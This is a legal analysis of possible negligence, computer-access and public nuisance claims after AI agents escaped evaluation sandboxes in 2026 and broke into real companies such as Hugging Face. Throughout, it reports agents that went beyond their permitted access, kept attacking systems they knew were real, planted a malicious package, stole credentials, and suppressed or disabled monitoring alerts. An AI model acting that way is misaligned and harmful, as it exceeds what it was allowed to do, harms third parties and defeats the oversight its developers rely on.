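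Most of Hugging Face's spending on the intrusion probably went on staff time, outside investigators and new credentials. To recover these costs in negligence, it could first try to show that the intrusion damaged its property. It had to rebuild compromised machines, and a court might accept that a server is damaged once its owner can no longer trust it. Courts disagree about whether data and software count as property for this purpose. The argument would be much stronger if the agents had wiped disks or destroyed the only copy of something. A claimant that proves property damage can usually also recover the financial losses that follow from it.

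Hugging Face could also argue that the reason for the rule doesn't apply. The agents broke into its systems directly, so a court could compensate it without allowing claims from every business that lost working time because of the attack. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), though few other states go as far. A chemical leak from a railway tank car had forced an airline out of its terminal at Newark, and the court allowed the airline to claim for its lost business because the railway could have foreseen harm to that particular group of neighbours.

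California makes an exception where the two sides have a special relationship. Its Supreme Court recognised the exception in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), where a builder's delays in work on a restaurant's premises had lost the restaurant business. A developer's private test has no such connection with a company that its agent happens to enter, so the exception fits these claims poorly.

Pennsylvania law may be more favourable to these claims. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees sued a medical centre after criminals stole their personal data from its computers and used it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court held that the economic loss rule did not bar their claim, because the employer's duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. A company that an agent has broken into could argue that the developer's duty is also independent of contract. But the employer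 in *Dittman* had collected the data itself, and a court might confine the decision to organisations that hold other people's information.

Statutes on unauthorised computer access let a victim sue without proving negligence, but these claims raise difficulties over intent. In a negligence claim, the victim's prospects may depend more on which state's law applies than on how careless the developer was.

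### The breaches during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

In all of Anthropic's cases, Claude was given a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was wrongly told in the prompt that it had no internet access, and the agents left the test environment. In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it continued after recognising that the system was real.

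Mythos 5, a more recent model, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

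Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's notice, they might never have known they had a claim.

Anthropic later gave investors further details in the filing for its stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the filing covers four models and describes sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. In one session, a model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. The length of these sessions would help a claimant, because even someone who checked the logs only once per working day would have had a fair chance of stopping some of them.

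Less is public about Meta's case. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, records that a Meta model exploited a vulnerability in a real third-party service. Press reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta had not confirmed this.

Gemini entered the systems of three companies. In one case it guessed the password of a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and in the other two it used login details it had found in public code repositories. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google also says it made sure the companies heard about the breaches, but saw no need for a public announcement because the model had done no damage. These details come from Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's. If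 Google is right about the damage, the companies would have no negligence claim, however careless the test was. They might dispute that there was no damage if they had to pay someone to find out what Gemini had opened.

Irregular ran the test environment in all of these cases. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each pointed to a misconfiguration involving the firm. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular admits that "human oversight" led its engineers to give a fictional target the name of a real domain. It normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one. The environment also had unintended internet access.

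The published accounts differ on two points that a court would want to settle. The first is how many evaluation scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, while Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Leaving several scenarios connected to the internet is a more serious mistake than an unlucky choice of name, because it suggests that nobody was checking the connections at all. The second point is who caused the misconfiguration. In July, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and its partner. In its filing for investors, as reported by Hindustan Times, Anthropic attributes the open connection to an error by the partner, whose instructions required internet access to be off. The emails and specifications the two companies exchanged before the tests would probably show which version is right.

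### Defences and the division of fault

A developer or evaluator will argue that it took reasonable measures and that the breaches were very hard to catch. Irregular makes a fair case for this. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools are of limited use in a hacking test because they flag nearly all of the hacking that fills its logs.

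These are good reasons why a reviewer might miss a breach in the logs, but they don't explain why nobody tested whether the machines could reach the internet. An engineer can do that before the first run. Anthropic concedes that careful validation of every internet path and real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular writes that implementing existing safeguards better could prevent most such incidents. These admissions make the defence of reasonable measures look weak for the misconfigured tests. The defence may be stronger where agents defeat a barrier that competent people had checked.

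The developer can also argue that the claimant was careless. Anthropic says that Claude got in through basic flaws such as weak passwords, and Irregular says that the company with the matching domain lacked several common security practices. Hand's formula applies to claimants too; in *Carroll Towing* itself, the court found that the owner of the sunken barge, who was claiming compensation, had been careless. Setting a strong password takes almost no effort, so a company that did without one may have to bear part of its loss. But many systems on the internet are badly protected, and a developer that tests hacking agents has to expect them to find some. The security company that scanned the malicious package has a stronger defense against a charge of carelessness, since installing suspicious software was part of its job. However, Anthropic believes that the company's scanner wrongly treated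 packages from the registry as safe to install.

In most states a jury divides responsibility by percentages, and state law determines what those percentages mean for payment. Suppose a small company loses $5 million, and the jury finds the developer 50% responsible, the evaluator 35% and the company itself 15%. Assume also that the economic loss rule is no obstacle. The results differ sharply between states:

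| State | Most the company can recover in total | Most it can collect from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | $4.25 million | $4.25 million |
| Texas | $4.25 million | $2.5 million |
| Virginia | Nothing | Nothing |

In California, each defendant is liable for all of the victim's economic loss except the victim's own share, so the developer might have to pay $4.25 million and then recover $1.75 million from the evaluator. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own percentage unless it is more than 50% responsible. Virginia is one of the few states that still bar a negligence claim if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm.

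These differences matter because evaluators are much smaller than the developers that hire them. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. Irregular could probably pay the damages from one modest intrusion, but perhaps not from a large one that affected many companies. In California the developer would bear the risk that the evaluator runs out of money, and in Texas the victim often would.

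The right percentages would vary by breach. Irregular chose the fictional name and ran the environment, so it would probably take a substantial share in every case. The developers decided to test their models without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access without making sure that this was true. A developer is also responsible for how it trained the model. Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising a real company, which increases Anthropic's share of that breach. A jury might reduce Google's share somewhat if Gemini stopped, as Google says it did.

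Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A claimant would certainly quote that line. But Anthropic wrote it in the context of a blameless review, in which engineers look for causes without accusing anyone, so a court is unlikely to read it as agreeing to pay the evaluator's share of the damages.

### When a developer cannot delegate its duty

A company generally isn't liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. Anthropic, Meta and Google could rely on this rule, since Irregular is a separate business with its own engineers. The rule does not protect a developer from liability for its own mistakes, which might include hiring an unqualified evaluator, giving it unclear instructions or never checking its work. Anthropic may be at least partly at fault if the open connection came from a misunderstanding, as the company first said.

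A company also keeps some duties no matter whom it hires. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a car's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. California's Supreme Court held the car's owner liable, although the owner had done nothing careless, because the duty to keep brakes in working order was too important to pass to someone else. Courts have made a similar exception for work, such as demolition next to an occupied building, that is especially dangerous unless someone takes particular precautions.

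A claimant could argue that containment belongs in the same category. The developer built the agent, chose to switch off its safeguards and benefits from the results, and the people at risk have no say in which evaluator the developer hires. The argument is reasonable, but accepting it would extend the law. The existing exceptions grew out of cases about physical injury and damage, and judges may hesitate to apply them to losses such as the cost of replacing passwords.

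A non-delegable duty would matter most where the developer had done nothing wrong itself, or in a state like Texas, which usually limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault. In California, even without such a duty, a developer that is 5% at fault may have to pay the victim's whole economic loss, less the victim's own share, and then try to recover anything beyond its own 5% from the evaluator.

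### Harm that reasonable care would not prevent

Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for harm caused by rogue agents. He is concerned with risks to third parties that reasonable care cannot eliminate.

Using the earlier figures, suppose the developer spends its $2 million and reduces the yearly probability of an escape from 20% to 5%. Outsiders still face an expected loss of 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million a year. Removing the remaining risk would cost another $6 million, so under Hand's formula the developer can reasonably decide not to. If an agent still escapes, the developer has not been negligent, and the victims bear the whole $50 million. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for strict liability to close this gap.

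Hawthorne's doubt is well founded for agents that can defeat good barriers, but it fits most of the 2026 breaches poorly. Anthropic and Irregular describe failures that ordinary checks could have prevented, and OpenAI had several warnings. In these cases, negligence seems a suitable test of the developers' conduct, and the economic loss rule is the more serious obstacle to compensation. Irregular expects that existing safeguards may not be enough as models become stronger. If so, the gap Hawthorne describes would grow.

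CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has told investors it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Companies preparing to sell shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, so the warning is not an admission of fault. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, and that the law on such claims is unsettled. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that Anthropic says it could face claims even from customers who configured and supervised the agent themselves, including claims for bodily injury and property damage, to which the economic loss rule would not apply.

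Those caps apply to parties that have signed a contract with Anthropic. A company that Claude broke into during a test may never have signed one, in which case Anthropic could not use a cap against it.

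## The computer-access suit by a public interest group

On 29 September 2026, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion. LASST accuses OpenAI of violating section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's law against hacking, and does not claim negligence. The economic loss rule does not bar this kind of claim, but the claimant has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly.

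LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was taking no action (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the intrusion serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit" (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). He gave no legal reasons, though OpenAI could offer several. News coverage up to mid-November mentions no ruling.

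### What section 502 forbids

LASST invokes three prohibitions in Section 502. The first bars knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing such access. The second bars taking or using data without permission. The third bars knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant", meaning code such as a virus that changes or transmits information without the owner's consent. The first suits the case best because it expressly covers causing access, while the wording of the other two fits a defendant that did the act itself.

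Section 502 is a criminal law, but it also lets the owner of an affected system sue for compensation. The owner can recover what it reasonably spent to find out whether the intruder had altered or deleted anything. Hugging Face could therefore claim much of the cost of its investigation without arguing that a compromised server is damaged property, and it has three years to sue. LASST owns none of the computers, so it can't use this part of the statute and needs another law to sue under.

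### Whose knowledge counts

No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint addresses this by alleging both that the agents themselves "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

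The agents' own words make the allegation about them sound plausible. The complaint, citing the METR report and an OpenAI blog post, says some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" and another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an employee had written those words, OpenAI would be in serious trouble, because the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. But that rule concerns people, and a court would have to extend it to count a model's written reasoning as the company's knowledge.

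Existing law covers the allegation about OpenAI's staff, but LASST needs better evidence to prove it. Under California's Penal Code, "knowingly" means being aware of the facts that make an act an offence; the defendant doesn't have to know that the act is illegal. LASST would therefore have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew agents were entering computers they had no permission to use. OpenAI says it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off their access. Unless an earlier message turns up, LASST will struggle to prove actual knowledge of this intrusion.

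LASST's case therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI knew about earlier escapes. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as OpenAI failing to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control. The complaint notes that OpenAI took the compromised internal service offline on 5 July and resumed its evaluations two days later.

Knowing about earlier escapes would amount to wilful blindness only if OpenAI also deliberately avoided finding out more. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose reasoning a California court might borrow, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service before restarting the tests, which suggests they thought they had fixed the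 problem. That may have been careless, but it is hard to call it deliberate ignorance. LASST's case would be much stronger if it found evidence, for example, that an engineer had asked to check whether agents were reaching other companies and a manager had refused.

So far, LASST has built much of its account from reports that OpenAI and METR chose to publish, but it may be able to get more evidence through the lawsuit. In California's state courts, a claimant can normally start demanding documents ten days after serving the lawsuit. LASST could ask about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which neither published report explains.

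LASST could also argue for a looser reading of the statute, in which OpenAI only had to know that it was launching the agents. The complaint ties the violation to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to set tasks that the agents couldn't solve as intended, and OpenAI certainly knew about the safeguards. But section 502 is also a criminal law, and if launching the program were enough, a prosecutor could charge any engineer whose software accidentally entered somebody else's system. Courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour (the rule of lenity), and they can't easily give the same word a looser meaning just because the claimant is a nonprofit.

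The case would be harder if a developer knew how often its agents escape. Anthropic's review of its tests found that about one run in 23,500 had led to a breach. If a developer learned this about its own tests and started another 100,000 runs without changing anything, the chance of at least one more breach would be about 99%, assuming every run carried the same independent risk. The developer would be almost certain that an agent would break into someone's computers, but wouldn't know whose. Courts have been wary of treating this kind of statistical certainty as knowledge. A builder who puts up enough skyscrapers can also be almost certain that a worker will die, but he isn't considered to have knowingly killed one. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI had such a figure in July, but developers that now count their incidents will find it harder to claim they didn't know the risk.

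The knowledge requirement can favour developers that don't monitor their agents. A developer that reads its agents' reasoning as they work will sometimes learn of an intrusion while it is happening, and risks liability under section 502 if it lets the run continue. A developer that never reads it may escape liability under the statute unless a claimant can prove wilful blindness. Negligence law has less of this problem, because failing to monitor can itself be careless.

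### What Assembly Bill 316 forbids a defendant to argue

LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. Assembly Bill 316 created the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant can't defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST says that OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents and is responsible for what they did.

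The section does not affect other defences. OpenAI could still present evidence that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. In a negligence case, for example, OpenAI couldn't argue that it isn't responsible because the agents decided by themselves to attack Hugging Face, but it could argue that a company that had left its credentials exposed was partly at fault.

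The argument that nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion is harder to classify. LASST would probably call it the forbidden argument in different words, since the reason nobody knew is that the agents were acting on their own. OpenAI would reply that it is only denying something LASST has to prove. OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument, because section 1714.46 takes away a defence but doesn't relieve a claimant of proving each part of the claim. The section is therefore likely to help claimants more in negligence cases, where they don't have to prove that anyone knew about the intrusion, than in this one.

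### The federal statute and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would be harder to use than section 502. It covers anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, whereas section 502 uses the word "knowingly". Congress changed the federal wording from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, partly to protect people who open someone else's files by mistake. A private claimant also needs a loss of at least $5,000, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes. Hugging Face would probably meet that threshold easily, because the costs of responding to an intrusion count towards it. But the Act bars private claims for negligently designed software, and OpenAI would surely argue that this covers a faulty sandbox.

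In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed many more machines than he expected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to attack only practice targets, so a claimant would have trouble proving that OpenAI intended even the access.

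*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading decision on AI agents under both statutes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, issued it on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI agent that can shop on Amazon when its user asks. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site and sued in November 2025. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction in March, a temporary order that would have kept the agent off the site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either statute. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon then asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

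The agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. After examining how the software worked, the court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. As National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains, the court reasoned that the federal statute applies to people and legal entities, and that the agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

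Amazon's claim under California's section 502 failed for much the same reason. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that this law also concerns "the person accessing or causing the access". The court thought that person was still the user, even if California defines access more broadly.

OpenAI's position is very different from Perplexity's. Shoppers had sent Perplexity's agent to Amazon, whereas OpenAI had built its agents, started them and set their task, with no outside user involved. If the person using the tool is the one who accesses the computer, OpenAI is the obvious candidate. It might answer that the agents directed the attack from a machine they had taken over at another cloud provider, so its own servers did not contact Hugging Face. That is unlikely to persuade a judge, since human hackers routinely work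 through hijacked machines.

But calling the agent a tool also weakens LASST's case. A tool can't know anything, so the agents' remarks about infrastructure hacking would not supply the knowledge that section 502 requires. LASST would then have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew. The Ninth Circuit expressly limited its ruling to the facts before it and left tort claims open. California's state courts also don't have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute.

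### How a group that nobody hacked can sue

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so a claimant can base a claim on a violation of section 502 without owning any of the computers. Until 2004 almost anyone could sue under the statute on the public's behalf. Voters changed the rule after some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses. A private claimant must now have lost money or property as a result of the practice.

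LASST claims lost staff time as its injury. Its complaint alleges that staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the intrusion, and that it has given three briefings. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals outside its network. The court held that such costs can satisfy the statute if the organisation was responding to a threat to a mission it already had and did not spend the time preparing the lawsuit.

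OpenAI will probably dispute that LASST meets either condition. LASST exists to warn officials about dangerous technology, so it may have been doing its normal work, in which case the intrusion did not divert its resources. Lawyers who research the legal issues for a briefing may also be doing much of the research for a complaint. Unlike the doctors' association, which was helping its own members, LASST was not helping anyone the intrusion had hurt. The small number of hours matters less, because California courts accept even a trifling loss.

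OpenAI can also cite a newer federal decision, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant. That case concerned the limits on federal courts and doesn't bind California courts, but LASST's briefings look much like the activities the Court described. LASST has a reasonable argument under current California law, and the outcome may depend on its timesheets.

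Other private groups will have to show a stake of their own. A coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's attorney general filed the state's suit against OpenAI four days later, and he doesn't have to show lost money to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

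### What LASST could win

Even if LASST can't prove knowledge, it can rely on the Unfair Competition Law's separate ban on unfair practices. The complaint argues that OpenAI unfairly leaves others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. California courts haven't settled on one test of unfairness, but a common one weighs the harm from the conduct against its usefulness, much as Hand's formula does. Under that test, the restart of 7 July could count against OpenAI even if no one knew what the agents would do next.

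LASST is seeking an injunction, and private claimants can't recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law. To grant an injunction, the judge would normally have to find that the conduct is likely to happen again. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, OpenAI has pointed out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. Those steps are relevant to whether an injunction is necessary, though they don't excuse anything that happened in July. LASST can reply by citing OpenAI's later disclosures that its agents had probed other targets, including government websites.

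The order LASST requests would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, including through its agents. Section 502 already forbids that, and judges tend to dislike injunctions that only tell a defendant to obey the law. The order would also leave the dispute over "knowingly" unresolved, because if OpenAI didn't knowingly cause the July intrusion, the injunction wouldn't have prevented it. An order requiring OpenAI to check every route to the internet before a test, and to keep someone on duty who can stop the test, would be easier to enforce and much more likely to protect other companies from an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

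## California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion and other escapes by its agents. Several states were already suing the company over ChatGPT, but this was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

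Bonta accuses them of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which LASST also relies on, and of creating a public nuisance. Under the nuisance claim, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models even if none of the companies whose systems its agents entered ever sues. No court has tested the allegations or ruled on either claim.

### What Bonta alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centers on the allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed their protections for testing, and ran them in an environment with flaws they could exploit. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment.

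Most of this matches OpenAI's August report, which describes the earlier alerts, but the accounts differ on how OpenAI learned it had lost control. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the August report, OpenAI's responders found the stolen credentials themselves on 20 July and then contacted Hugging Face. The discrepancy probably won't matter much, because in either version about a week passed before OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

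Bonta also describes incidents involving other organisations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* lists RubyGems, a repository of reusable code; the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia; and Australian government websites. The agents allegedly obtained non-public data from the Australian sites in June, before the Hugging Face attack in July. This helps to show that the danger extends to services many people depend on. If OpenAI discovered the June incident only later, however, the incident doesn't prove that the company should have foreseen the July attack.

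The Unfair Competition Law claim rests partly on OpenAI's public statements. Bonta alleges that the company promised close monitoring and secure sandboxes while breaking its own internal policies. He only has to show that those promises were likely to mislead people, not that any customer relied on them. OpenAI could reply that words like "robust" are too vague to be false. An assurance of constant oversight would be easier to check, since alert logs and staff rotas show whether anyone was watching.

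Bonta's evidence includes two findings from OpenAI's research. In early October, the company disclosed that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later, OpenAI published a finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers need to know about such findings, but OpenAI may publish fewer of them if plaintiffs keep citing them in complaints.

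### What the state has to prove

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, even if some suffer more than others. According to Reuters, Bonta alleges that OpenAI impeded Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services.

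The state doesn't need a victim who lost money, and the economic loss rule has little bearing on a request to end a danger.

Bonta may also find it easier than LASST to prove knowledge. LASST has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused its agents to access other people's computers. In the leading California nuisance case on a dangerous product, the court required proof that the defendants knew the product was hazardous. If a judge applied the same standard to OpenAI's tests, Bonta would have to prove that the company knew the tests were dangerous, but he would not have to prove that anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

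The usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance. A judge can also make a defendant pay to remove a danger it has already created. Neither remedy compensates victims for past losses, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover what it spent in July.

Bonta could also demand documents before suing, which a private claimant normally can't. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that his office began investigating after the Hugging Face attack. On 1 October, he announced that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. He alleges that OpenAI obstructed the inquiry and supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

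Which side is right depends on what the subpoenas asked for and when the answers were due. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after announcing the subpoena, a short time for a company to search and review millions of records. The lawsuit gives him a second way to get the records, through discovery, which he can ask the trial judge to enforce.

### Lead paint, opioids and the limits of nuisance

American courts disagree about whether public nuisance covers harmful products as well as blocked roads and polluted rivers. In California, ten cities and counties sued paint companies over old houses' lead paint, which can damage children's brains. A state appeals court largely upheld their victory in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) because the companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Rhode Island's Supreme Court had rejected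 a similar claim in *State v. Lead Industries Association* (2008), partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it harmed people.

Courts split similarly over opioid painkillers. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson and declined to extend nuisance law to the making and selling of lawful products. The following year, a federal judge in San Francisco, applying California law, held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks.

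The Rhode Island and Oklahoma decisions would help OpenAI less than they helped the manufacturers. OpenAI had never sold the research model that carried out most of the attack, and it was running the agents itself at the time. It had far more control over them than a paint company has over paint applied to a wall decades ago. A factory whose fumes drift across a neighbouring town is a closer comparison, and courts have treated such fumes as a nuisance for centuries.

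OpenAI's better argument is that the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers violated no public right. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, distinguishes a right that the public holds in common from a private right that each person happens to have. Blocking a highway violates a public right. Everyone has a right not to be burgled, but a burglary violates only the rights of the people who live in the house, and this is still true if there are a hundred burglaries. Hugging Face's right to keep intruders out of its servers looks like a private right.

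Bonta will probably answer that the danger extends well beyond the organisations that agents have already entered. He writes that any product or service relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The *ConAgra* decision gives him some support, because the court found that the community had a shared interest in protecting children from lead paint even though the paint was on the walls of private homes. A court could plausibly extend that reasoning to a shared interest in a usable internet, but this would be a considerable step.

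The interference must also be unreasonable, so a judge would weigh its harm against the value of the conduct. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI would prefer that the judge consider the value of testing as a whole, which is high.

But an order to secure the test environment would preserve most of that value. OpenAI would lose the time and money it saved by testing as it did, and it is hard to see how that loss could outweigh the harm. OpenAI's case would be stronger for tests that deliberately include internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 did.

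### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made 27 of these incidents public by the time Bonta sued, so at least 54, or about two-thirds, were not yet public. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound like similar attacks. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure refers to losses of control that OpenAI reported, not to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

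Counts of OpenAI's incidents vary widely with the definition of an incident. Florida's attorney general refers to several dozen hacks by 25 September and, as National Law Review reports, to tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating. The larger figure includes cases of agents bypassing guardrails and setting up message boards. To judge the danger to the public, a court would need to know how many of the 80 incidents reached computers outside OpenAI. Bonta says the company refused to give him detailed information about all of them, so he may not know that number.

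OpenAI could also object that the figure means little without the number of tests. If it had run a million tests, 80 losses of control would be one in 12,500. That rate may matter in a negligence case, but the total matters more in a nuisance case, because the public is exposed to every escape, however many tests ended safely.

The gap between 27 and 80 is also awkward for OpenAI because on September 16th it published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". It may have good reasons for not having published the rest two months later. Some incidents might have been harmless, or an affected organisation might have needed time to fix a weakness. Whether any law required OpenAI to report them is a separate matter.

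### The two hours on 20 September

Bonta also relies on an episode after OpenAI had introduced what it called security hardening. On 20 September an agent allegedly left its environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

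If the allegation is true, OpenAI's monitoring worked but its containment failed, because an alert doesn't restrain an agent unless a person or an automated system ends the run. Two hours is an improvement on 19 July, when responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but it is still a long time to leave an agent running outside the systems it is allowed to use.

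Bonta could argue that OpenAI could have paused runs automatically on any serious alert with little disruption, since staff could restart a run if the alert proved false. The amount of disruption depends on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI's alert history would show. Automatic pauses might make training impractical if the monitoring tool raised 50 false alarms in a day, but if it raised one a week, OpenAI would have little excuse for waiting for a person to step in.

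The episode also matters for the remedy. OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the faults behind the July attack and that a court has nothing left to abate. The escape two months later, through defences the company had just strengthened, is evidence that the danger continued. OpenAI can answer that using a chatbot is far less serious than attacking a company. It had also paused all training of its most capable models by 25 September without a court order.

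### Penalties, profits and the injunction

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, the sum for the two defendants is

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total rises quickly if a judge counts something smaller than an incident:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
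|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action in the records that Hugging Face recovered | About 17,600 | $88 million |

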